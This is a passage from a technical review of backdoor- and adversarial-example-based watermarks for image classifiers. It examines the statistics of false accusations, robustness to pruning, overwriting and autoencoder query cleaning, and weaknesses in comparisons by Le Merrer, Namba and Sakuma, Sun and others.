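The second algorithm queries the suspect service with the key and counts the errors. The marked model makes none, but an altered copy may make some, so the owner has to set a limit on how many errors to allow.

Le Merrer and colleagues derive it from the assumption that an unmarked model is equally likely to assign a key image to the correct class or to the class across the boundary. They argue that the key images lie so close to the boundary that only these two classes matter. In their survey, Li and colleagues add that the equal numbers of true and false adversaries support the probability of one half.

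On that assumption, and if the answers are independent, checking a key of n images is like tossing a fair coin n times. There are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. The number of sequences with exactly z errors is C(n, z), the number of ways to choose z images out of n. The probability of exactly z errors is therefore

P(z errors) = C(n, z) / 2ⁿ

The number of errors an unmarked model makes on the key images follows a binomial distribution. With 100 key images, the mean is 50 errors and the standard deviation is 5. The probability of a false positive is the sum of the probabilities of all error counts that would pass the check. Le Merrer and colleagues want this sum to stay below 0.05, a common threshold in statistics.

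| Key size | Errors allowed | Probability that a coin-tossing model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 0.044 |
| 100 | 42 or fewer | 0.067 |
| 20 | 5 or fewer | 0.021 |
| 20 | 6 or fewer | 0.058 |

The paper gives limits of 42 errors for 100 key images and 6 for 20. It describes 42 as the largest number of errors an owner can tolerate, which is one too many by its own criterion. The algorithm still works with these limits because it declares a model marked only if the error count is strictly below the limit. A check programmed from the text, with "at most 42", would wrongly declare 6.7% of coin-tossing models marked.

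Equation 4, which defines the quantity to count, contains a similar slip. It adds up a term that equals 1 when two models give the same answer and 0 when they differ, so it counts matches. But the text describes the result as a distance that should be near zero for an altered copy of the marked model, so it should count mismatches. The algorithm does count mismatches, and the experiments follow the algorithm, so the slip affects only readers who start from the equation.

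Even a correctly programmed check that allows 41 errors in 100 will wrongly flag about one honest developer in 23, if the coin-toss assumption is exactly right. An owner who checks 50 unrelated services should therefore expect to accuse about two of them. Allowing at most 34 errors reduces the rate to below one in a thousand. The stricter limit makes little difference to catching an intact stolen copy, but a copy that an attacker has damaged may escape.

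### Where the figure of one half comes from

The unmarked model from which the owner made the key always fails the check. It mislabels every true adversary and correctly labels every false one, because those were the conditions for entering the key. With 50 of each, it makes exactly 50 errors. A model with a 50% chance of labeling each input correctly would pass 4.4% of the time.

An independently trained model took no part in selecting the images. Let a be the share of true adversaries that it labels correctly and b the share of false adversaries that it labels correctly. Since the key contains equal numbers of both,

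watermark accuracy = (a + b) / 2

For the original model, a = 0 and b = 1, which gives one half. For another model, the result is one half only if a and b happen to add up to 1. Two examples show how far from one half it can be.

If ε is tiny, the key images look almost exactly like ordinary digits. The true adversaries are digits that already lay very close to the original model's boundary, and an unrelated model with a slightly different boundary will usually classify them correctly. If it classifies 85% of the true adversaries and 99% of the false ones correctly (a = 0.85, b = 0.99), it scores 92% and the owner wrongly accuses its developer. If ε is large and the perturbation transfers well, it fools other models about as often as it fools the original. An unrelated model then misclassifies most true adversaries and also some of the false ones, which the original model classified correctly,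 perhaps by luck. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the score is 35% and the owner does not accuse the developer.

The method therefore depends on adversarial examples transferring between models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) explains that the key images also fool independent models, and that fine-tuning then makes the owner's model and its derivatives classify these images differently from independent models. Adi and colleagues call the approach promising but object that nobody knows exactly when adversarial examples transfer, or whether someone could reduce the transfer.

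If the probability that an unmarked model labels a key image correctly is even modestly above one half, the model is much more likely to be mistaken for a marked one, and a larger key makes this worse. The next table varies that probability while keeping the limits of 5 and 41 errors and still treating the answers as independent.

| Probability of a correct answer | False positives with 20 key images | False positives with 100 key images |
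|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 13% | 62% |
| 70% | 42% | 99% |

Using more key images, which normally makes a statistical test more reliable, here only gives stronger evidence that the suspect model does better than a coin flip, and an innocent model may well do so too. A model that resists one perturbation of this kind also probably resists many others, so its answers are unlikely to be independent, and unmarked models will differ from each other more than they would under a binomial distribution. Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is crude and call for a better one. Lukas and colleagues later measured the answers of unmarked models instead.

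### The MNIST experiments

Le Merrer and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with three networks from the website of Keras, a programming library. The CNN, a convolutional network, has a test accuracy of 99.3%. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer and reaches 98.4%. The IRNN, a recurrent network, processes its input as a sequence and reaches 99.18%. It has fewer than a third as many parameters as either of the others.

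The researchers generated about 30 keys per network, in sizes of 20 and 100 images, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They kept only the keys that the network learned within 50 passes over the key, or 1,000 for the IRNN. This selection is fair because an owner can do the same, but the results describe keys that were relatively easy to embed.

#### Loss of accuracy

The larger keys reduced accuracy more than the smaller ones, though the difference was slight for the CNN and the IRNN. Le Merrer and colleagues describe the loss from a 100-image key as slight, but their results for lightly pruned models suggest that it was noticeable for some networks. After they marked the CNN with 100 images and removed the smallest quarter of its weights, its accuracy was 98.3%, one point below the unmarked original. The IRNN's accuracy was 99.1%, almost unchanged, and the MLP's was 95.1%, down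 3.3 points.

Pruning probably caused little of this loss, because removing half or three quarters of the CNN's weights did not lower its accuracy further. The MLP's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points more when the pruned share rose from a quarter to a half. If the mark caused most of the loss, it raised the MLP's errors on 10,000 test digits from about 160 to nearly 500. That is a large loss on such an easy dataset for an owner who sells the model on its accuracy.

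#### False positives

To test how often the check wrongly detects a watermark, the researchers trained new unmarked networks of all three designs and queried each with keys made for each design. In seven of the nine combinations, the check correctly found no watermark, including those where the unmarked network had the same design as the marked model.

The other two combinations produced false positives. Keys made for the IRNN led the owner to accuse unmarked CNNs and MLPs. Key size made no real difference, as one would expect if the coin-toss assumption was wrong for these models. The false positives probably occurred because the IRNN processes images so differently that a perturbation computed against it has little effect on a CNN or an MLP, which still recognises the slightly altered digit.

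Le Merrer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 key images and four values of ε. The false positives also occurred at 0.025 and 0.1 but disappeared at 0.5. The researchers conclude that an owner should choose a high ε for the dataset, so that the perturbation is strong enough to stop an independent model from classifying the key correctly.

The advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the reasoning behind the test. The test treats an unmarked model's answers as coin tosses because it assumes the key images lie very close to the boundary. With 784 pixels, a perturbation of strength ε moves an image by up to 28ε, which is 0.7 at ε = 0.025 and 14 at ε = 0.5. The smallest ε worked badly and the largest worked well, which is the opposite of what should happen if closeness to the boundary made unmarked models guess. The safety of a strong key more likely comes from transfer, which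 pushes an unmarked model's score down to around one half or below. In that case, the limit of 41 errors is cautious for strong keys but much too high for weak ones.

A high ε also has drawbacks. At 0.5, a black background pixel can turn mid-grey, so an operator who looks at the queries would notice that they are odd. False adversaries also become scarce. Le Merrer and colleagues could obtain at most 294 for the CNN and 251 for the MLP from the 10,000 test digits. A 100-image key uses 50, so there were only enough for five keys per network without reusing any. Li and colleagues consider the method effective on MNIST but warn that an owner has to tune the perturbation carefully.

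The experiment also answers part of a criticism in *DeepSigns* (2018), which introduced a rival watermark of the same name. The paper says that frontier stitching does not address integrity and could produce many false positives in practice. Le Merrer's team did measure false positives and suggest a remedy, but they measured them on only one easy dataset and three designs. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also developed DeepSigns, later found false positives on their own unmarked models.

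A dishonest owner could exploit the same weakness by making a key with a tiny ε, registering it with a time stamp, and later accusing almost any good digit classifier of being a copy. A court would therefore need more evidence than a high score on a registered key. It could ask for the same key to be run on several models known to be unrelated to the owner.

### Pruning, compression and overwriting

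In their robustness tests, Le Merrer and colleagues count only attacks that leave the model with at least 95% accuracy. All three networks started above 98%.

The pruning attack set between 25% and 85% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest. The overwriting attack turned 1,000 MNIST test images into new adversarial examples, 20 times the number of true adversaries in a 100-image key, and fine-tuned the marked model on them. Accuracy was then measured on the remaining 9,000 test images. The table shows the average number of key images that the altered model got wrong, the share of marks that the owner still recognised, and the model's test accuracy after the attack.

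| Network | Attack | Key images lost, of 100 | Marks recognised | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 25% pruned | 0.1 | 100% | 98.3% |
| CNN | 50% pruned | 0.3 | 100% | 98.4% |
| CNN | 75% pruned | 3.6 | 100% | 98.3% |
| CNN | 85% pruned | 34.0 | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| IRNN | 25% pruned | 14.0 | 100% | 99.1% |
| IRNN | 50% pruned | 59.9 | 0% | 98.7% |
| IRNN | 75% pruned | 84.4 | 0% | 14.8% |
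| MLP | 25% pruned | 0.4 | 100% | 95.1% |
| MLP | 50% pruned | 0.7 | 100% | 94.7% |
| MLP | 75% pruned | 9.6 | 100% | 91.5% |
| MLP | 80% pruned | 24.4 | 100% | 87.7% |
| CNN | Overwriting | 17.8 | 100% | 98.3% |
| IRNN | Overwriting | 37.4 | 88.4% | 98.9% |
| MLP | Overwriting | 27.7 | 100% | 97.2% |

The mark in the CNN survives heavy pruning. After an attacker deletes three quarters of the weights, the model still classifies more than 96 of 100 key images correctly. At 85% pruning, the average number of errors is still below the limit, but results vary enough between keys that about one mark in five is lost. By then the model has fallen below the 95% floor anyway.

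The MLP's mark also survived every level of pruning, but only the lightest pruning left the model above the accuracy floor. The marked MLP was already so close to that floor that almost any damage disqualified the attack, so the 100% figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they look.

The watermark fails on the IRNN. Pruning half the weights instead of a quarter lowers the accuracy of the stolen model by 0.4 points, and the owner no longer recognises any of the copies. Changing the error limit would not help, because the pruned copy gets about 60 key images wrong, more than the 50 that the original unmarked model gets wrong by construction. Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that the structure of some networks makes them resistant to marking, and leave the question to future work.

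The journal version adds compression by singular value decomposition (SVD), which approximates a layer's table of weights by the product of two thinner tables that together hold fewer numbers. Unlike pruning, which deletes only some weights, SVD slightly changes nearly all of a layer's weights. The journal version's conclusion mentions only one weakness against compression, the IRNN at 50% pruning.

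#### What overwriting tests

Overwriting did more harm than moderate pruning, at least to the CNN and the MLP, but the owner still recognised every mark in both. In the IRNN, the average of 37.4 errors is only about one standard deviation below the limit, so some losses were to be expected. Its 88.4% recognition rate corresponds to 23 of 26 marks. The CNN's averages are consistent with a set of 19 keys. If one mark in ten were vulnerable, 19 successes in a row would still happen about 14% of the time, so the reported 100% does not rule out a vulnerability of that size.

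The attack is also milder than its name suggests. When a thief overwrites a logo watermark with a second one, the model has to learn new wrong answers. Here the thief trains the model to label new adversarial images correctly, as the owner did with the key images, so the new training should partly reinforce the old. The model still got some key images wrong, probably because the new training shifted other parts of the boundary.

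A thief could also attack the watermark by continuing to train the network on ordinary, unperturbed images. This requires no other data, and the training does nothing to preserve the bulges in the decision boundary around the key images. These experiments don't include this attack, but later comparisons do.

The owner still has one advantage in all of these cases because, as Le Merrer and colleagues point out, a thief without the key cannot tell whether an attack has worked. A cautious thief would have to keep altering the model, possibly losing more accuracy.

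### Innocent models that resist adversarial examples

All the unmarked networks in the false-positive experiment had ordinary training, but some developers use adversarial training for reasons unrelated to watermarking. Namba and Sakuma object that frontier stitching is exactly the same procedure as adversarial training, and that the check can therefore mistake an unmarked model for a marked one.

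Frontier stitching differs slightly from adversarial training. Adversarial training usually generates new perturbed images throughout training, against the current state of the model, and aims to make the model resistant everywhere. Frontier stitching uses a few dozen fixed images and changes the decision boundary only near them. The owner's check cannot detect this difference because it tests only the key images, which a stitched model and an adversarially trained model both classify correctly for the same reason.

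A rough calculation suggests that an innocent, adversarially trained network could be mistaken for a copy. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network mislabelled 17.9% of adversarial images at ε = 0.25, the strength Le Merrer's team used for most of their keys. An innocent network with that error rate on a 100-image key would get about 18 images wrong, few enough to pass easily as a copy. True adversaries are harder than average because the owner picked them for fooling a model. But even a network that failed on 60% of the true adversaries and 10% of the false ones would make only 35 errors, and the owner would still accuse its developer.

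The available reply is to use a large ε, which Le Merrer and colleagues advised for dealing with false positives among ordinary models and which may help here too. A developer who trains against perturbations of a certain strength gets a model that resists roughly that strength, and a key made with twice the ε may still fool it. On pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no amount of training can make a model resist every change of that size. However, a single step of the fast gradient sign method is much less destructive, and a network trained on strongly perturbed digits might resist it. The reply is therefore plausible but unproven until someone trains unmarked models adversarially at several strengths and queries them with keys at ε = 0.5.

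A large ε is also easier to use with digits than with photographs. A white 7 on a black background remains legible under heavy grey speckle, while the same perturbation can hide the detail that separates one breed of dog from another. If people can no longer recognise the key image, its "correct" label means little, and the owner is again teaching the model an arbitrary answer.

An owner could also add a control, as the IBM patent does with clean pictures. Along with the key, the owner would send new adversarial images made from the original model in the same way but never used for fine-tuning. An adversarially trained model should do about equally well on both sets, while a copy of the marked model should do clearly better on the key, unless fine-tuning has made it resistant to such images in general. The control doubles the number of queries, but a few hundred queries cost almost nothing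 at the prices online services charged in 2017.

### Copies that are not exact

Le Merrer and colleagues assume that the thief starts from an exact copy of the marked model, and they list two situations their experiments do not cover. One is transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, such as recognizing letters instead of digits. They cite early evidence that a model's trained resistance to adversarial examples may not survive transfer. The watermark check also has a simpler problem, since a model that now outputs letters cannot return a digit label such as "7".

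The other is model extraction. A thief who trains a new network on the marked model's answers will mostly send it ordinary images, on which the marked and original models almost always agree. The narrow bulges around the key images barely affect these answers, so the new network has little to learn them from. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) lists weak transfer to surrogate models and possible vulnerability to fine-tuning and retraining as drawbacks of watermarks made from adversarial examples.

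Extraction puts two requirements for the key images in conflict. The owner wants images that independent models get wrong, to avoid false positives, but also needs an extracted copy to answer them as the stolen model does, even though the thief trained the copy from scratch like any independent model. Li and colleagues describe a later proposal that addresses this conflict by searching for "conferrable" adversarial examples, which fool a model and its surrogates but not independently trained models. They report very good results against surrogate models. As with a backdoor, the owner recognises a copy by a shared mistake, but the model already makes this mistake without being trained to.

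Le Merrer and colleagues suggest two extensions to their method. An owner could use universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool several classifiers at once. This should make it harder for an innocent model to pass. The owner could also record which wrong label a suspect model gives, or its class probabilities, instead of only whether each answer is right. Two models that both mistake the same 7 for a 1 have more in common than two that mistake it for different digits, and the current check doesn't capture this difference.

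## The 2021 side-by-side test with cleaned queries

All three watermarks rely on the suspect model receiving the key images as the owner sent them. Query modification, an attack introduced by Namba and Sakuma in 2019, alters the images on arrival. *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2021) used this attack to compare the logo watermark, the noise watermark and frontier stitching with a new method. The new method performed best, but some of the marks it beat were only weakly embedded before the attack.

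### Rebuilding images with an autoencoder

Namba and Sakuma clean images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list. The list can't hold every detail, so training favours whatever helps to rebuild the training images. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs hasn't learned to reproduce the word "TEST" or random grain, so both tend to fade from its output. Once the logo is gone from a stamped car, the watermarked model classifies the image as "automobile" and the owner counts a miss.

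Rebuilding also blurs images that never carried a mark. Namba and Sakuma found that cleaning every query costs the service too much accuracy, so their attacker first picks out suspicious ones. One sign is a large reconstruction loss:

loss(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖²

Here AE(x) is the rebuilt image, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The other sign is a large shift in the model's class probabilities when it receives the rebuilt image instead of the original. Namba and Sakuma set each limit at a level that 95% of ordinary images stay below, so the attacker rebuilds at most about one in ten ordinary queries.

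On CIFAR-10, the two signs together flagged at least 98% of the logo images and all of the noise and frontier stitching images. On MNIST, they flagged all of the logo images, but only 49% of the noise images and 23% of the frontier stitching images. The shift in probabilities is an especially poor way to detect frontier stitching images, because the marked model should give the same correct answer before and after cleaning.

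Lukas and colleagues class this kind of attack as input preprocessing and note that the attacker needs full access to the model, which somebody running a stolen copy has. *Free Fine-tuning* (2022) ranks input preprocessing as the biggest threat to these watermarks because it usually requires no knowledge of the watermarking scheme, the model or the training data. That reasoning fits simple operations such as smoothing and scaling better than it fits an autoencoder, which needs suitable images to learn from. Cleaning the queries leaves the watermark in the model's weights, so the owner's check works again if the thief sells the model to somebody who runs it without the cleaner.

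### What cleaning did in 2019

Namba and Sakuma tested nine kinds of key image on the network ResNet-32. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their attacker held images the owner had not used, equal in number to 1% of the MNIST training set, 5% of GTSRB and 10% of each CIFAR set.

Every mark started with a watermark accuracy of 100%. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the autoencoder rebuilt all the key images and, separately, after an attack that pruned the model and retrained it for ten passes. The researchers set the pruning attack to the strength that weakened each mark most without lowering test accuracy by more than ten points. The logo is the word "TEST" in grey.

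| Dataset | Attack | Logo | Noise | Frontier stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cleaning | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Pruning | 0.3% | 20% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Cleaning | 39% | 5.1% | 90% |
| GTSRB | Pruning | 2.5% | 6.6% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cleaning | 6.9% | 1.4% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 57% | 7.0% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cleaning | 6.4% | 0.8% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pruning | 88% | 16% | 57% |

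Cleaning ruined the logo and noise marks on colour photographs but damaged frontier stitching much less. Among the five logos that Namba and Sakuma tried on CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy after cleaning ranged from 1.7% for an abstract symbol to 39% for a red heart. With the detection step in place, the thief lost a modest amount of test accuracy on CIFAR-10, between 2.0 and 2.8 points for models carrying these marks.

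The logo may have scored high on MNIST because the model learned to assign "0", the key label, to a feature common to rebuilt digits, rather than because the letters survived. The full attack lowered MNIST test accuracy by 5.6 points for the model with the grey "TEST" logo, but by only 0.2 for the frontier-stitched model. The logo-marked model therefore evidently misclassified many rebuilt digits that had never carried a logo. Namba and Sakuma could have tested this explanation by giving the model rebuilt digits without the logo and counting how many it labelled "0".

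A stolen model with a low score can still be identified in some cases. Namba and Sakuma also measured how well the answers separate marked from unmarked models, using AUC, the probability that a marked model matches more of the key than an unmarked one, with ties counting half. The grey "TEST" kept a high AUC on every dataset with 20 key images, even though only 6.9% of the stamped CIFAR-10 photographs still drew the answer "airplane". If the matches are independent, a marked model at 6.9% gets at least one of 20 right about three times in four. An unmarked model rarely calls a ship an airplane, so even one or two matches are some evidence that a model is marked. An owner whose decision threshold is close to 100%, as in Namba and Sakuma's own definition of the check, would disregard that evidence.

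Their remedy was to give the cleaner nothing to remove. They took 30 ordinary training images, left the pixels alone and assigned wrong labels. Retraining erased such a mark almost at once, so they added a technique called exponential weighting, which multiplies each weight θ in a layer by

exp(T·|θ|) / max exp(T·|θ|)

where the maximum runs over all the weights in that layer. With T = 2 and a largest weight of 1, a weight of 0.1 shrinks to about a sixth of its size, while the largest stays as it is. The large weights then do nearly all the work, and pruning the small ones changes little. With 20 key images, this mark had an AUC of 1 under both attacks on all four datasets.

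### Outside images in an eleventh class

Sun and colleagues also chose key images without a pattern, but took them from a different dataset. They used 100 handwritten zeros from MNIST for a clothing classifier and 100 photographs of apples from CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Like Zhong and colleagues in 2020, they put the key images in a new, eleventh class.

The method also identifies licensed users. Sun and colleagues hide a short text such as "user fp0" in each key image by overwriting the last binary digit of some pixel values, which changes each value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each user receives one of the images and submits it as a pass. The service lets the user in if it can read a registered text from the image and the model assigns the image to the eleventh class. All 100 passes worked on both models.

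This double use conflicts with the need to keep the key secret. Every licensed user holds a key image, so a user who later steals the model knows that the key images show apples and could refuse to answer queries that contain them. Sun and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot remove the extra class. That may be right, but a thief can ignore the eleventh output, as with Zhong and colleagues' version.

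### The side-by-side results

The comparison used two older network designs, LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s trained to classify Fashion-MNIST, and the much larger VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10. To embed their own mark, Sun and colleagues mixed the 100 key images into the full training set. This did not reduce test accuracy, which went from 90.31% to 90.35% on LeNet-5 and from 89.07% to 89.22% on VGG-16. They trained the autoencoder on a tenth of the training data and passed the key images through it.

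| Network and dataset | Mark | Watermark accuracy before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | Logo | 69% | 11% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 25% | 14% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | Frontier stitching | 88% | 91% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | Outside images, extra class | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Logo | 100% | 15% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Noise | 99% | 16% |
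| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Frontier stitching | 51% | 35% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Outside images, extra class | 100% | 85% |

The most solid result is that the logo and noise marks on VGG-16, both almost perfectly embedded, each lost more than 80 points. Namba and Sakuma had found the same weakness on CIFAR-10 with a different network and a different autoencoder, so it does not depend on one choice of design. If a watermark relies on a pattern laid over a colour photograph, a thief with a modest supply of photographs can probably suppress most of the response.

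It is less clear whether the owner would still recognise the copy. Sun and colleagues define a decision threshold T but give it no value. If unmarked models matched each key label with a probability of one in ten, 15 or more matches out of 100 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, too often to support an accusation. If they matched only one in fifty, which is more realistic for a legible car with a small logo, 15 matches would be strong evidence. Judging the result requires the score of an unmarked VGG-16 behind the same cleaner, since a blurred car may look more like an airplane than a sharp one does. Sun and colleagues had such a model, because they report its test accuracy.

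Sun and colleagues also give no test accuracy for ordinary images passed through the autoencoder. It rebuilt colour photographs less well than greyscale clothing images, and they blame this for their own mark's drop to 85%. If a thief cleaned every query this way, the same poor rebuilding would make the model's answers less accurate for paying customers. Namba and Sakuma's attacker avoids most of that damage by first selecting which queries to clean, but Sun and colleagues report no such step.

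### Why frontier stitching can gain from cleaning

On LeNet-5, frontier stitching scored three points higher after the attack than before it. Three images out of 100 is a small change, but there is a good reason for the score not to fall. If an owner perturbs a picture of a sneaker and labels it "sneaker", the marked model should classify it as "sneaker" because it was fine-tuned to do so. If the cleaner removes the perturbation, the model still classifies the picture as "sneaker" because it is accurate on ordinary images. Cleaning can even turn a key image that the embedding had failed to fix into a match.

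The same cleaning lowers the owner's score on a logo or noise key, because the correct answer then counts as a miss. A cleaner that restored every picture perfectly would push the score towards 100% for a frontier stitching key and towards zero for a logo key, whichever model was tested. Ranking the marks by their scores after cleaning therefore confuses whether the mark survived with whether the key label happened to be correct.

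The same cleaner would help an unmarked model in the same way. An unmarked LeNet-5 classifies about 90% of ordinary Fashion-MNIST images correctly. If the cleaner removed the perturbations, this model should match around 90 of the 100 key labels, and perhaps a few more, since the owner leaves out images that the original model already misclassified. The marked model's 91% would then be no evidence of copying. If the cleaner left most of the perturbation in place and the unmarked model scored 50%, the same 91% would be very strong evidence of copying. Sun and colleagues did not test an unmarked model behind the cleaner, so their result is consistent with either case.

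The problem also affects honest services, because some developers denoise incoming images simply to improve their models' answers. Le Merrer and colleagues' rule treats a model as watermarked if it makes at most 41 errors in 100 queries, so an innocent model that made ten errors behind such a filter would be wrongly flagged.

### Marks that never took hold

Before any cleaning, the noise watermark on LeNet-5 matched 25% of its key and frontier stitching on VGG-16 matched 51%. Both rates are too low for a working watermark, so these two cases can't show whether the attack removes one.

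A score of 51% means 49 errors on the 100 key images, too many to pass the method's own binomial test. If Sun and colleagues built the key in the standard way, the original model already matched 50 of the images, so embedding the mark added only one match. In that case, the later fall to 35% reflects how VGG-16 handles blurred photographs rather than the removal of a mark.

Sun and colleagues used other people's implementations of the competing methods. For frontier stitching, they used von Känel's public *adversarial frontier stitching* (2020), which includes a worked example on MNIST. The example makes 100 key images and then trains the model on those images alone for five passes. All 100 fit into one batch, so the five passes update the weights five times. Accuracy on the key necessarily starts at 50% and is 88% on the fifth pass, while test accuracy drops from 97.8% to 96.3%. The watermark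 then passes the script's binomial test, because the test tolerates many errors.

The instructions that accompany the code recommend more thorough training, on the key together with the ordinary data, until the model classifies the true adversaries correctly. Five adjustments might be enough for a small digit classifier but far too few for VGG-16. That would explain the 51%, though Sun and colleagues do not describe how long they trained, and their copy of the code may have differed. The repository changed as late as August 2021, according to its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *adversarial-frontier-stitching*. In any case, the check in von Känel's published version would have rejected a model with 49 errors.

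The weak noise mark on LeNet-5 is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues took the logo and noise code from another public project. They say they embedded all the marks under the same training settings, but not how many logo and noise images they trained on. If they used 100, as they did for their own mark, the network may have had too few examples. Namba and Sakuma argue that a logo needs a large key because the network has to learn the pattern in general. They used 40,478 stamped images on CIFAR-10, about one for every training photograph that was not already an airplane.

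*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the study of removal attacks described earlier, also used far more than 100 marked images. Its marked set was a tenth the size of the training data. The researchers marked a LeNet on MNIST and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with logos and with one fixed noise pattern. They trained on one part of the marked set and measured watermark accuracy on the rest, which tests whether the network has learned the pattern or only memorised particular pictures.

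Key size can't be the only cause, however, because the same noise method reached 99% on VGG-16. A larger network has more capacity to memorise odd examples, and LeNet-5 may have had too little. Other researchers have embedded all three marks successfully, so the low starting scores reflect this set-up. Repeated runs with new keys would have shown whether 25% was typical, but Sun and colleagues report a single figure for each mark.

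### How much the key images differ from the originals

Sun and colleagues also measured how much each method alters its images. They used the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes in pixel values. The table gives the average MSE over 100 key images.

| Mark | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | 718.27 | 203.58 |
| Noise | 291.7 | 298.96 |
| Frontier stitching | 454.82 | 629.92 |
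| Outside images, extra class | 0.044 | 0.015 |

The last row confirms that pixel values run from 0 to 255 here. A text like "user fp10" has nine characters, or 72 binary digits. About half of them will already match the digits they replace, so roughly 36 pixel values change by 1. Averaged over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST picture, these changes give an MSE of 0.046, close to the reported 0.044. On a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE would be 65,025 times smaller.

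This makes it possible to work out how strongly Sun and colleagues perturbed the frontier stitching images, which the paper does not state. A perturbation of strength ε, measured on the scale from 0 to 1, changes each pixel value by at most 255ε here. No squared change can then exceed (255ε)², and neither can their average:

MSE ≤ (255ε)², so ε ≥ √MSE / 255

For CIFAR-10, the square root of 629.92 is 25.1, and dividing by 255 gives ε ≥ 0.098; the Fashion-MNIST figure gives ε ≥ 0.084. Both results are consistent with ε = 0.1, the value in von Känel's example, which would allow an MSE of up to 650.25. The measured values can be lower than this maximum because pixels with a zero gradient do not change, and black pixels cannot get darker once the image is stored in the usual format. Fashion-MNIST pictures have large black backgrounds, which may be why their MSE is further below the maximum.

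The calculation gives only a lower limit on ε, since a larger ε could produce the same MSE if more pixels were kept from changing by the full ε. If the test used 0.1, Le Merrer and colleagues saw false positives between some networks on MNIST at that setting. A comparison at that strength therefore needed to include unmarked models, even if no cleaner altered the queries.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the table that an attacker would easily notice the three older kinds of key image but miss theirs. MSE is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, because it doesn't show how concentrated the change is. On CIFAR-10 the logo has the lowest MSE of the three, yet a legible word on a photograph is the easiest to spot. If the logo covered 7% of the pixel values, like the four-letter example earlier, the values under it changed by about 53 out of 255, while the rest of the photograph stayed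 the same. Frontier stitching changes values by about 25 across nearly the whole picture.

For the extra-class method, the figure measures only the hidden text, because it compares each apple image with the same image before the text was added. Even without seeing the text, an operator could become suspicious if someone sent a hundred handwritten zeros to a clothing classifier. Software may detect such queries less reliably than a person would. Namba and Sakuma's detector flagged only 27% of the images of a handwritten 1 that they sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

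### Attacks on one mark and a missing rival

Sun and colleagues also tested their own mark against fine-tuning and pruning, but did not run those tests on the other three. They fine-tuned each marked model for 30 passes on 5,000 images from the test set, and watermark accuracy stayed at 100%. With less than 60% of the weights pruned, it remained above 91% on LeNet-5 and above 99% on VGG-16. These results are good, but they can't be used to rank the marks, particularly since frontier stitching had withstood pruning well in Namba and Sakuma's experiments.

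The comparison also omits the existing method most similar to the new one. The third IBM watermark also uses clean images from an unrelated task, and differs mainly in giving them an existing label. Namba and Sakuma had already tested it on CIFAR-10 with handwritten 1s labelled "airplane", and its watermark accuracy was still 100% after the autoencoder cleaned the queries. Clean images from an unrelated task can therefore resist the autoencoder without an eleventh class, so that class may not have contributed to Sun and colleagues' result under query modification.

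Putting the apples in a class of their own might partly explain why Sun and colleagues' mark resisted fine-tuning. In Namba and Sakuma's test, ten passes of retraining on 5,000 images, without any pruning, cut the IBM mark on CIFAR-10 to 1%. Sun and colleagues' mark survived 30 passes on the same number of images. But the two teams used different networks and optimisers, and a lower learning rate alone can preserve a mark. To separate the effect of the class from the effect of the pictures, one could train one VGG-16 with the apples labelled "airplane" and another with the apples in their own class, then fine-tune both in the same way.

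## Eleven watermarks against informed attackers on five datasets

Sun and colleagues tested one attack on two networks, and two of the watermarks they compared had barely been embedded. Lee, Song and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, first posted in 2021. They argue that earlier researchers tried too few attacks on their own watermarks and overlooked adaptive attackers, who know which watermarking method the owner used. They therefore ran six known attacks on eleven watermarks, then designed attacks for each method. When the fine-tuning attacker knew the method, the noise watermark and frontier stitching did much worse, while the logo watermark did better on average.

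### 55 marked models and six attacks

The five datasets are MNIST, GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Lee and colleagues embedded each watermark in one classifier per dataset, which gives 55 marked models. They call the logo watermark WM_content, the noise watermark WM_noise and frontier stitching WM_adv. The name WM_adv could refer to any watermark made from adversarial examples, but they cite Le Merrer and colleagues' paper for it.

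In four of the six known attacks, the thief tries to stop the owner from recognising a stolen model. These attacks are fine-tuning, pruning, model extraction, and detecting key images as they arrive. In the other two, the thief claims to be the owner, using either a forged key that the stolen model already matches or a second key trained into the model.

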